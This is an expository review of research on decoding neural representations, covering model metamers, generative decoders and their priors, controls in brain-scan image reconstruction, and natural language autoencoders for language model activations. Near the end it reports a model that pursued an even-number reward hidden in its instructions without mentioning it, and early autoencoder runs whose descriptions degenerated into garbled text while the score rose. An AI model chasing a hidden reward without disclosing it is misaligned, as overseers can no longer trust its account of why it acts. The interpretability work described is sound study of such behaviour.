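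Metamers from the last stages of SimCLR and three other self-supervised networks were also nearly unrecognisable, although some of these networks did better at intermediate stages. Training networks on artificially restyled images makes them rely more on shape than on texture, but their metamers were no more recognisable than those of ordinary networks.

The same thing happened with sound. Participants heard two-second speech clips and had to pick the word spoken in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word.

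### Adversarial training and metamers shown to other networks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns to label adversarially altered images correctly, made the metamers easier to recognise in every version tried on image networks. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this effect. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The scores also somewhat overstate how closely the networks match human perception, because people can often choose correctly among 16 options even when an image is badly distorted.

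Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't seem to be what makes the metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted such changes equally well, but the one that smoothed its internal signals before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex.

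Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Most of them failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the image networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Each network therefore seems to ignore many differences that both people and other networks detect, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

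People might have peculiarities of their own, and we can't rule that out because nobody can run this search on a brain. The researchers reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them.

### What accuracy had hidden

A network can classify photographs very well and still ignore differences that people find obvious. Ordinary accuracy can't reveal this, because the test set contains only photographs. A linear probe would not reveal it either. If a noise pattern and a photograph of a bear have almost the same embedding, the probe will usually classify both as bears.

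Two broader kinds of evaluation also did not predict how recognisable a network's metamers would be. Accuracy on distorted or unusual images, such as line drawings, had a slightly negative correlation with recognisability in both versions tested. The other evaluation measures how well a network's activations predict responses in the visual cortex, and none of its correlations with recognisability were significant after correction for multiple tests.

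A network that outputs its input unchanged would pass the metamer test perfectly, although it recognises nothing. The search also doesn't sample all metamers evenly, so we can't tell what share of them look like noise. And the representations of a photograph and its noise-like metamer have a correlation close to 1 but aren't identical, so a trained probe might still tell them apart, as it might with the confusing CLIP pairs.

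### Why one method gives noise and another gives photographs

The two methods give seemingly opposite results for SimCLR's ResNet-50 backbone. RCDM decodes the backbone's embedding of an animal into nearly identical photographs, while a search from noise produces images that people can hardly recognise.

A simplified encoder shows why. Suppose that the encoder is linear, so that f(x) = Wx, and that the search reduces $\|Wx-Wx_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ from a starting image $x_0$. The gradient is $2W^\top(Wx-Wx_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is always a combination of the rows of W. The search therefore never changes the part of the image that W ignores. If P is the projection onto the directions that W reads, the search ends at

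$$x^*=P\,x_{\mathrm{ref}}+(I-P)\,x_0$$

The result matches the photograph only in what affects the encoder's output, and the rest comes from the starting noise. If the encoder were linear and its embedding as short as a ResNet-50's, the noise would determine 98.6% of the directions in pixel space. Real networks are not linear, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it explains why the result can still look like noise after 24,000 rounds.

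A generative decoder also has to match what the encoder reads, but it fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanies it in photographs. An ideal one draws images from

$$p(x\mid h)\propto p(x)\ \text{ if } f(x)=h,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural photographs. For random noise, p(x) is practically zero, so the decoder never draws it, however well it matches the embedding.

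The two methods can give opposite results for the same encoder without either being wrong. In the four-image example, suppose the squares fill the whole frame and the circles leave the corners blank. An encoder that reads only the colour of the centre pixel and whether one corner pixel is filled can distinguish all four images. Probes for shape and colour score 100%, and a decoder trained on the four images rebuilds each one perfectly. But a search from noise returns noise with those two pixels set correctly. The decoder succeeds because the two pixels are enough to identify which of the four images was encoded, but the search can return any possible image, and the two pixels determine almost nothing about the rest of it.

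So the restricted search better shows what someone could learn from the embedding of an ordinary photograph. The unrestricted search matters more when inputs may be unusual or manipulated, or when evaluating claims that a network recognises things the way people do.

Feather and colleagues partly restricted the search on an ordinary AlexNet by adding a smoothness penalty. People recognised more of the resulting metamers, but still fewer than when the metamers came from an adversarially trained AlexNet and were made without the penalty. The penalty also tended to make the activations match less well.

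In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate realistic scenes and tested whether people would mistake them for the original photographs. Each of 45 participants looked at a photograph until their eyes had fixed on one to ten places. During a five-second pause, the diffusion model generated a new scene from DINOv2's patch vectors for those places and its vectors for a blurred copy of the whole photograph. The participant then saw either the original or the new scene for 0.2 seconds and judged whether it was the same as the first image.

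People judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same as the original. When the method used randomly chosen places instead of the ones the viewer had fixated, the figure was 27.7%, which is not a significant difference. In a follow-up with ten people, it was 54.5% for the full method, 45.8% with only the blurred copy and 8.4% with only the fixated places. The full method's rate nearly doubled between the two experiments, so the exact percentage depends heavily on the set-up. The scenes that people judged to be the same are metamers for people, regardless of what DINOv2 outputs for them. They show that a decoder with a strong prior can turn encoder features into images that people accept as the original after a short delay. The same encoder could still treat noise as a match for a real image.

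### Metamers shared by several networks

If each network has its own peculiarities, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching networks every ten steps of the search. One group had four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and another had four vision transformers.

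Networks that weren't used to make the convolutional group's late-stage metamers could still recognise them, with an average accuracy of about 42%. In most of the team's earlier experiments, accuracy on late-stage metamers was below 20%. The transformer group's metamers looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers, but other networks often misclassified them, so a metamer can look natural without preserving the object.

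The paper calls the convolutional metamers more human-like, but its evidence comes from other networks and image-quality scores, not from tests with people. "Late" here means 80% of the way through each network, while Feather and colleagues found the worst results at the very end. Matching four networks also constrains the image more than matching one, which could bring the result closer to the photograph even if the networks had no peculiarities. A fairer comparison would match the same number of activations from a single network.

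Ono, Yamashita and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026), using models that predict brain responses to images. They built the models on 80 image networks from 15 architecture families and made 9,000 metamers, each matched to all the models of one family. The mean error was 0.087 for models from that family and 0.413 for models from other families, where 1 is the average squared difference between the responses to two unrelated photographs. Some advantage for the same family is inevitable, since the search used those models. Still, the results show that models fitted to the same brain data can differ considerably in which image changes they ignore. Researchers have also made metamers for models outside vision and sound, for example in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph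 Neural Networks* (2025).

### A search without gradients

The standard search needs access to the network's gradients, which a brain or a closed commercial system doesn't provide. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that needs only measured responses. It keeps a single output, such as the score for "cup", near its original value while changing the image as much as possible, as measured at some earlier stage of processing. An evolutionary algorithm tries 50 variants at a time and keeps the best.

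Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed pose or the number of objects. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one. But stretching later layers made the adversarially trained network's images harder to recognise, while the ordinary network's images were easiest to recognise when they came from the late layer.

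The researchers also made metamers with Feather and colleagues' method and had other networks classify both kinds of image. These are the average accuracies of ordinary networks, in percent:

| Method | Ordinary ResNet-50, middle layer | Ordinary ResNet-50, late layer | Adversarially trained, middle layer | Adversarially trained, late layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metamers | 93.9 | 31.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
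| Stretch-and-Squeeze | 47.6 | 77.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 |

For the ordinary network's late layer, Stretch-and-Squeeze images were much more recognisable than metamers, even though the method fixes only one number and a metamer has to match the whole layer. This is probably because the method searches only the outputs of an image generator trained on natural pictures. Tausani and colleagues note that this generator seems to pull the results strongly towards natural statistics. The method therefore falls between the two kinds of search.

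The low recognition rate of 31.0% may partly reflect a failed search, because the search in this replication evidently did not match the ordinary network's late layer closely. That network's late-layer metamers were still at a distance of 357 from their originals in that layer, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same class. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The original study included checks meant to exclude such failures.

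### Readout Representation: many embeddings for one image

Metamers are different images with nearly the same embedding. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, studied the reverse case, where the same image can be recovered from very different embeddings. They argue that an embedding should count as representing whatever someone can recover from it, even if no image produced it.

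They took 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise to the activations at one layer, and searched for the image whose activations were closest to the noisy ones. They measured the damage as c, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. If the activations have variance Var(h), the noise variance needed for a given c is about

$$\sigma^2\approx \mathrm{Var}(h)\left(\frac{1}{(1-c)^2}-1\right)$$

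At c = 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations. The search still returned images that correlated above 0.9 with the originals for the early layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network. Results were similar for DINOv2's early and middle layers.

This is possible because early layers are highly redundant. VGG19's first layer outputs about 3.2 million numbers for a 224 by 224 image, 21 times as many as the image has colour values. Most random changes to those numbers don't correspond to any change in the image, so the search can't reproduce them. If the layer were linear, only about 1/21 of the noise's energy would affect the result.

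The search also used a technique called Deep Image Prior, which adjusts the weights of an untrained image-generating network rather than the pixels themselves. The network's architecture favours smooth pictures, which could by itself have removed some of the noise, so Onoo and colleagues ran two controls.

In one, they removed the prior and adjusted the pixels directly. They describe their findings as robust to this change, but show the results only as curves and example images, without a table of values. In the other, they kept the prior but removed VGG19 and added the noise directly to the pixels. The table gives the largest c, averaged over images, at which the search still recovered the image. All results in the table used the prior. The middle column compares the number of values at each layer with the number in the image.

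| Where the noise was added | Values relative to the image | Largest tolerable c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 1 | 0.32 |
| First block of VGG19 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Second block | 11 | 0.78 |
| Third block | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| Fourth block | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Fifth block | 0.7 | 0.11 |

The prior alone tolerates noise up to 0.32, so it can't account for the results from the first three blocks. The fourth block is barely better than the pixels, with results that varied greatly between images, and the fifth is worse. The claim that an image corresponds to a broad region of embeddings is therefore well supported for early and middle layers, but not for late ones, where metamers turn into noise.

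Onoo and colleagues also found that images of pure noise tolerated no damage, and they link tolerance to how well a network has learned an image. The prior offers a simpler explanation, because a generator that favours smooth pictures will struggle to reproduce noise. With CLIP, the search was unstable and often returned a single flat colour. This suggests a failed search more than missing information, since other decoders recover recognisable pictures from CLIP-style encoders.

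## Controls on the decoder: what comes from the embedding and what from the generator

Every image that a generative decoder draws depends on both the embedding and the decoder's prior. Bayes' rule shows how the two combine. For two candidate images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an embedding h,

$$\frac{p(x_1\mid h)}{p(x_2\mid h)}=\frac{p(h\mid x_1)}{p(h\mid x_2)}\times\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right comes from the encoder and the second from the prior. If the encoder gives both images the same embedding, the first ratio is 1, and the prior alone determines how often the decoder draws each of them.

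### When nine circles in ten are red

Suppose 90% of the circles in the four-image example are red. Encoder A still gives every circle the same code, so it doesn't record their colour. A decoder trained on these images learns the proportion and makes 90% of the circles red, whatever the colour of the original.

Suppose 90% of circles are red and the rest are blue, and the embedding doesn't record colour, so the generator draws red 90% of the time whatever the input. Three samples decoded from a red circle will all be red 73% of the time, and by Bordes and colleagues' rule, the constant red would count as information in the embedding. The average score also looks good, since 82% of samples have the right colour (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The error is visible only when blue circles are tested, because their samples are also 90% red, and a random test set of ten circles has a 35% chance of containing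 no blue ones.

The re-encoding test can't detect this, because red and blue circles have the same code. More training wouldn't help either, since a perfect decoder for encoder A would behave the same way.

### Limits that hold for any decoder

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) derive limits on false details that hold whichever decoder is used. They consider the general problem of recovering an image x from a measurement y = f(x) + e, where e is a small amount of noise. An embedding can be treated as such a measurement. The feasible set of y contains every realistic image that could have produced y, and the set's diameter is the largest distance between two of those images.

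The triangle inequality shows why the diameter matters. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both feasible and the decoder returns $\hat x$, then

$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\|x_1-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x_2\|$$

so the decoder's error is at least half the distance between them for one of the two images. For encoder A's circles, red (1, 0, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1) are 1.41 apart at each pixel. The purple compromise is wrong by 0.71 for both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. A decoder that returns only realistic images has to choose red or blue, so it is wrong by the full 1.41 for one of them. In this example, requiring realism doubles the worst error.

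Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a decoder's images are realistic and consistent with the measurement, its false details can't be larger than the largest diameter of any feasible set. They also prove that such a decoder must add some small false details if its samples for one measurement are too similar. The decoder would still pass the re-encoding test.

The problem matters in medicine. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of AI-accelerated brain MRI in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease.

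### Realistic pictures from brain scans

Most of the evidence about misleading priors comes from attempts to use fMRI scans to reconstruct what people see. These scans measure activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. A translator, often a linear regression, predicts image features from the voxels, and a generator turns the features into a picture. The scan takes the place of the embedding but is much noisier.

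Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). Both predict CLIP features of an image's caption, along with other image features, and pass them to a diffusion model. Their developers had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large collection of brain scans from people looking at everyday photographs. Brain-Diffuser's pictures captured most of the layout and meaning of those photographs.

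The team then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. The pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that looked little like the shapes. An older method, iCNN, which searches for an image whose features match the predicted ones, worked on both datasets.

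This comparison has two weaknesses. Deeprecon has far fewer scans per person than NSD, which could also have hurt the newer methods' results. And Deeprecon and iCNN come from earlier work by members of the same team, so the benchmark may suit their method. An experiment within NSD avoids both problems. The caption features of NSD's images form about 40 clusters, each of which the team could describe in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". They removed one cluster from the training data, trained the translator on the rest, and tested whether its predictions for the missing cluster were closer to that cluster's average than to any other's. Accuracy was often 0%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A translator trained on the same number of images from all the clusters did much better.

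The usual score largely missed this failure. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it is more similar to the true image than to one other test image. If the test set has k equally common categories, the other image comes from the same category with probability 1/k. Suppose that the method can't distinguish images within a category but picks the right category with probability q. Its expected accuracy is then

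$$\frac{1}{k}\times 0.5+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)q$$

With q = 1, this is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, even though the method recovers only each image's category.

### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues explain the failure on new categories by what they call output dimension collapse. Let the rows of X be the training scans and the rows of Y the features of the corresponding images. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, predicts the following features for a new scan x:

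$$\hat y=Y^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x=\sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

Every prediction the translator makes is a weighted sum of the training images' features $y_i$, with weights $m_i$ that depend on the new scan.

Suppose a translator is trained to predict encoder B's two numbers, shape and colour, but its training set contains only red circles, with code (0, 0), and blue squares, with code (1, 1). Any weighted sum of these codes has two equal numbers, so the translator can never output (0, 1), the code for a blue circle, even if the scan clearly shows one. A generator would then turn the wrong code into a well-formed red circle or blue square.

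With thousands of training images, the features usually vary at least a little in every direction, so the formula alone doesn't rule out new combinations. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, explains that the penalty on large weights still concentrates predictions on the directions in which the training features vary most. If those features form a few tight clusters, the predictions end up near the clusters.

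More varied training data can fix this. In Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations, a translator trained on enough clusters could identify a cluster it had never seen, but adding more data from the same few clusters was not enough. The required number of clusters grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Another remedy is to predict each feature from its own small selection of voxels. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) derives conditions under which such selection reduces error when data is limited.

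Decoders for image encoders usually learn from far more images than any brain study can provide, and they receive the real embedding instead of a predicted one. This problem should therefore affect them less, but a decoder trained on a narrow set of images could still fail in the same way.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

StableDiffusionReconstruction had generated five images for each test photograph and shown the one most similar to it. To test the effect of this selection, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, so that the scans no longer corresponded to any photograph. They generated five images from each shuffled scan, kept the best, and still obtained convincing examples.

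The red and blue circles show how much selection can raise scores. Encoder A's decoder paints a blue circle blue only 10% of the time. If someone draws five samples and keeps the best match, the chance of a blue one rises to 41%, and the average colour score across all circles rises from 82% to 94%, even though the embedding contains no more information about colour.

Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to argue that better generators can make a realistic appearance weaker evidence that a reconstruction is faithful. Suppose that 5% of a method's reconstructions are faithful and that all the faithful ones look realistic. If only 6% of all its reconstructions look realistic, 83% of those are faithful, but if all of them look realistic, only 5% are.

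Selection may also have affected a widely publicised 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, which reported reconstructing pictures that people had only imagined. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues repeated the analysis with the published code in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025). The original study's main figures had shown only one of the three participants, and results for the other two were visibly worse. The code also gave worse pictures for images the study had not shown, and the results changed from run to run. Shirakawa and colleagues could not match the quality of the published examples. They suspect these were the best of several attempts, but can't prove it.

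The critics also found that the study's evaluation was circular, because the method adjusts each picture until its features match those predicted from the scan, and the study then scored the pictures using the same kinds of features. When the critics generated pictures using only the predicted CLIP features, the results looked very different from their targets. Pairwise identification was still about 75% accurate when they measured similarity with CLIP, but near the 50% expected from guessing when they used pixel correlation. The critics are not neutral, since they come from the laboratory that developed iCNN, which the 2024 study had extended, but anyone with the code can check this result.

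### How little of the scan the decoder needs

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the brain signal a reconstruction method uses. A trained linear layer, the bottleneck, reduced the roughly 14,000 voxels in the visual areas to L numbers, and the rest of the method could use only those. The paper measured the quality of the reconstructed pictures at different values of L.

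With 30 to 50 numbers, the methods achieved most of their usual performance. With 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser retained the following shares of its original scores:

| Measure | Share of the original score |
| --- | --- |
| DreamSim (learned perceptual similarity) | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 95% |
| SSIM | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 89% |

Even these 50 numbers were partly redundant. About 16 principal components explained 95% of their variance, compared with 2,257 for the full scans.

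To interpret such scores, we need to know how well the generator does without any brain signal. Mayo and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers and retrained the method. Brain-Diffuser's pictures then had a CLIP similarity of about 0.48 to the originals. When they gave the generator the true image features, the similarity was about 0.88. A score of 0.6 is therefore less than a third of the way from the random baseline to the ceiling.

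The bottleneck limits the number of dimensions, not the number of bits. In principle, 16 yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 65,536 images, so 16 dimensions can carry a lot of information about which photograph a person saw. The experiment shows that these methods gain little from the rest of the scan, not that the scan contains nothing else or that most of each picture is wrong. Very small bottlenecks were enough to read brightness, contrast and edge strength, but the class of the main object kept getting easier to read as the bottleneck grew.

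The same experiment would be useful for image encoders. If a decoder's pictures are as good from 50 numbers as from all 2,048 in a ResNet-50 embedding, we learn little from the pictures about the rest of the embedding.

### Blurred faces from a language model

Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) initially mistook a decoder's prior for information in a language model. In *Do You Remember?*, they converted each picture of a face into 1,024 tokens and fed these to a language model that had been fine-tuned to describe skin conditions. They then trained a diffusion decoder to reconstruct each picture from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing the tokens. The reconstructions were blurred faces with roughly the right outline and skin tone, which suggested that the model had retained the coarse structure of the pictures.

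They then trained the same kind of decoder twice, with the same data and settings, once on the token embeddings before they entered the language model and once on the hidden states. The decoder given the embeddings produced clear faces, while the one given the hidden states produced only noise. Yu and colleagues concluded that the earlier blurred faces had come from the decoder's prior. This is plausible, since the decoder had learned only from pictures of faces and could draw a generic one without any information about the individual.

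Their further claim, that the hidden states contain almost no recoverable visual information, is not well supported. A diffusion decoder that learned to ignore useless hidden states should still draw generic faces. Noise suggests that training failed, perhaps because the hidden states have an unsuitable scale or format for this decoder. A more direct test would be to give the decoder that drew blurred faces another person's hidden states. If it drew the same face, the hidden states would not be affecting the picture.

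### Good pictures from an untrained encoder

A faithful reconstruction can also mislead people about what an encoder has learned. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) reconstructed photographs from VGG19 by searching for an image with matching activations. A copy of the network with random weights gave better pictures than the trained network, especially from the later layers. At the last pooling layer, the trained network's pictures barely showed outlines, while the random network's were still recognisable.

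For each layer, the team drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Even without this selection, the random weights gave a lower reconstruction error than the trained network.

*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) found the same using trained decoders instead of a search. It suggests that a trained network may discard details irrelevant to classification, or store them in a form that is harder to turn back into an image. A random network has not been trained to discard one kind of detail more than another.

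An untrained copy therefore shows whether training made a difference, for decoders as well as probes. Bordes and colleagues illustrated this comparison with a photograph of the Earth, drawing samples from an untrained ResNet-50 and from trained ones.

### Which control rules out what

| Control | What a good result rules out | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the decoder another image's embedding; the score should fall | The picture would match its target as well with any embedding | Whether the decoder recovers more than the category |
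| Give it the embedding of another image from the same category; the score should fall | The decoder only draws typical members of a category | Which details come from the embedding |
| Decode an untrained copy of the encoder; the trained one should do better | The architecture alone explains the result | Whether the property was absent from the untrained copy or just harder to decode |
| Narrow the embedding with a bottleneck; the score should fall steadily | The decoder needs only a small part of the embedding | Whether the unused part contains information |
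| Test on categories held out of the decoder's training | The decoder only chooses among familiar categories | Whether a failure is due to the embedding or the decoder |
| Test on images that break usual correlations | The decoder guesses a property from its context | Whether the result holds for ordinary images |
| Report every sample, or a random selection | The examples are lucky draws | Whether typical samples owe their quality to the prior |

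The first two controls can give very different results. Suppose that circles and squares are equally common, 90% of the circles are red, and 90% of the squares are blue. The table below shows how often a sample's colour matches the original image's when the decoder receives the embedding of the original, of a random image, or of a random image with the same shape.

| Encoder | Own embedding | Random image | Random image, same shape |
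| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (shape) | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| B (shape and colour) | 100% | 50% | 82% |

Shuffling the embeddings across all images lowers the colour score for both encoders, because shape helps the decoder guess colour. Shuffling them only among images of the same shape leaves encoder A's score unchanged, which shows that its embeddings contain no information about colour beyond what shape predicts.

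Zhang and colleagues propose a measure based on this comparison. If S is the average score with the right input, $S_{\text{shuffled}}$ the score after shuffling, and $S_{\text{chance}}$ the score from guessing, then

$$\tilde\Lambda=\frac{S-S_{\text{shuffled}}}{S-S_{\text{chance}}}$$

This measure is the share of the above-chance score that depends on having the right input. Shuffling across all images gives both encoders a value of 1 for colour, the value expected if the embedding explained everything. Shuffling within each shape gives 0 for encoder A and 0.36 for encoder B. The measure is new, and Zhang and colleagues say nobody has yet validated it on independent data.

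Recent brain studies have started to use such controls. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) shuffles the predicted features across 200 test images so that no image keeps its own, then generates pictures with the same settings and random seeds used for the unshuffled features. It also gives the generator the true image features, which shows how well the generator could do with perfect predictions.

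In a similar comparison, human raters see the target and two reconstructions by the same method, one from the right scan and one from a different scan, and choose the better match. Both reconstructions have the same prior, so looking realistic gives neither an advantage. In results that Zhang and colleagues compiled for images that participants had actually seen, raters chose correctly 49.6% of the time for StableDiffusionReconstruction, no better than guessing, and 80.1% of the time for Brain-Diffuser. Brain-Diffuser's reconstructions therefore do depend on the scan, despite its failures on new categories. However, recovering the category alone could account for much of this score.

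Images that break usual correlations, such as Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple and Allakhverdov and colleagues' photographs with swapped colour channels, serve the same purpose as the blue circles. A wrong result is harder to interpret than a correct one, because the decoder may perform poorly on unusual images, as the ImageNet-trained RCDM did on street-scene masks.

Researchers can avoid selecting lucky samples by deciding how many to generate and how to choose examples before they see the results. StableDiffusionReconstruction later switched to showing three of five images, chosen at random. *BrainFLORA* (2025) ranks the reconstructions of all test images by their similarity to the originals and shows twelve each from the top, middle and bottom.

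These practices are still uncommon. Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of imagined pictures against a list of ten reporting items. Only one study fully reported a control with mismatched or shuffled data, and five reported one partially. None reported how well the generator worked with the true image features, or how much the training and test images overlapped in meaning. Several were published before these problems were widely known, but researchers could still run both checks on existing data.

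## Text decoders for language models: the same method and the same doubts

Researchers also decode the internal states of language models, but into English sentences instead of images. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for every token. This vector, called an activation, is the counterpart of an image embedding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in English and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

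### Questions that nobody thought to ask

Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. A probe could have tested whether the activations encoded a guess about the user's native language, but only if someone had suspected this and collected labelled examples. The decoded descriptions included such a guess without anyone having to look for it. In one transcript, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the team to suspect faulty training data, and the team then found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

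*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, like probes, can't express a concept outside a fixed list. The logit lens expresses an activation as scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activation into a few directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each direction means.

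Some decoders answer free-form questions about an activation. This makes them more flexible, but the question can suggest the answer. A decoder asked whether the user is Russian might say yes because the question raised the possibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained question-answering decoders, and simple rewordings of the question shifted the decoders' scores by about 10%.

### From activation to English and back

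A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which reads it. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on a text and record one token's activation h at a chosen layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages, z.
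3. Give z to the reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from. A learned linear layer turns its last activation into an estimate of h, written AR(z).
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the error $\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

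$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. In its announcement of the method, Anthropic explained why it trains on reconstruction: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no direct way to check whether a description is accurate.

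This resembles the re-encoding test for images, except that the encoder in that test is frozen and can't adapt to the decoder's pictures. Here the reconstructor learns alongside the verbaliser, so the two could develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions did degenerate into garbled text while the score went up.

To prevent this, the team now begins with a warm-up in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both copies learn from these lists. After the warm-up, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, with a penalty for drifting from the warm-up style, raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign of a private code.

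The warm-up also teaches the verbaliser to write what Claude would guess about a model's thoughts. This gives it a prior, as training on photographs does for an image decoder. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and as with pixel error, we can't tell from the score whether the missing part matters.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A plausible description could still be irrelevant to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit, the word with which the model usually ended the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's own activation:

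$$h\;\to\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector may simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team edited the descriptions of one token in the formula to refer to a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting vector at that token made odd answers more common, and was more effective than adding a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured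 something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the original texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team recommends looking for repeated themes rather than trusting single details.

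The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to lower this rate by using a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, apparently because its descriptions became vague. Adding the judge only for a final 50 rounds, after 500 ordinary ones, made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss on most other tests.

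### Questions answerable without the activations

Checking claims against the text has a limit. Anyone who has the text can read it, so a decoder is useful only if it reports something about the model that the text doesn't reveal. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether the benchmarks for two earlier decoders required such information. A typical item gives the target model a text that mentions the United States, then asks the decoder for the country's currency. The decoder sees the target's activations but not the text. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question but no activations.

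| Method | What it receives besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIT (trained decoder) | Activations of all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes (untrained decoder) | Activation of one token | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model | The text | 64% | 68% |

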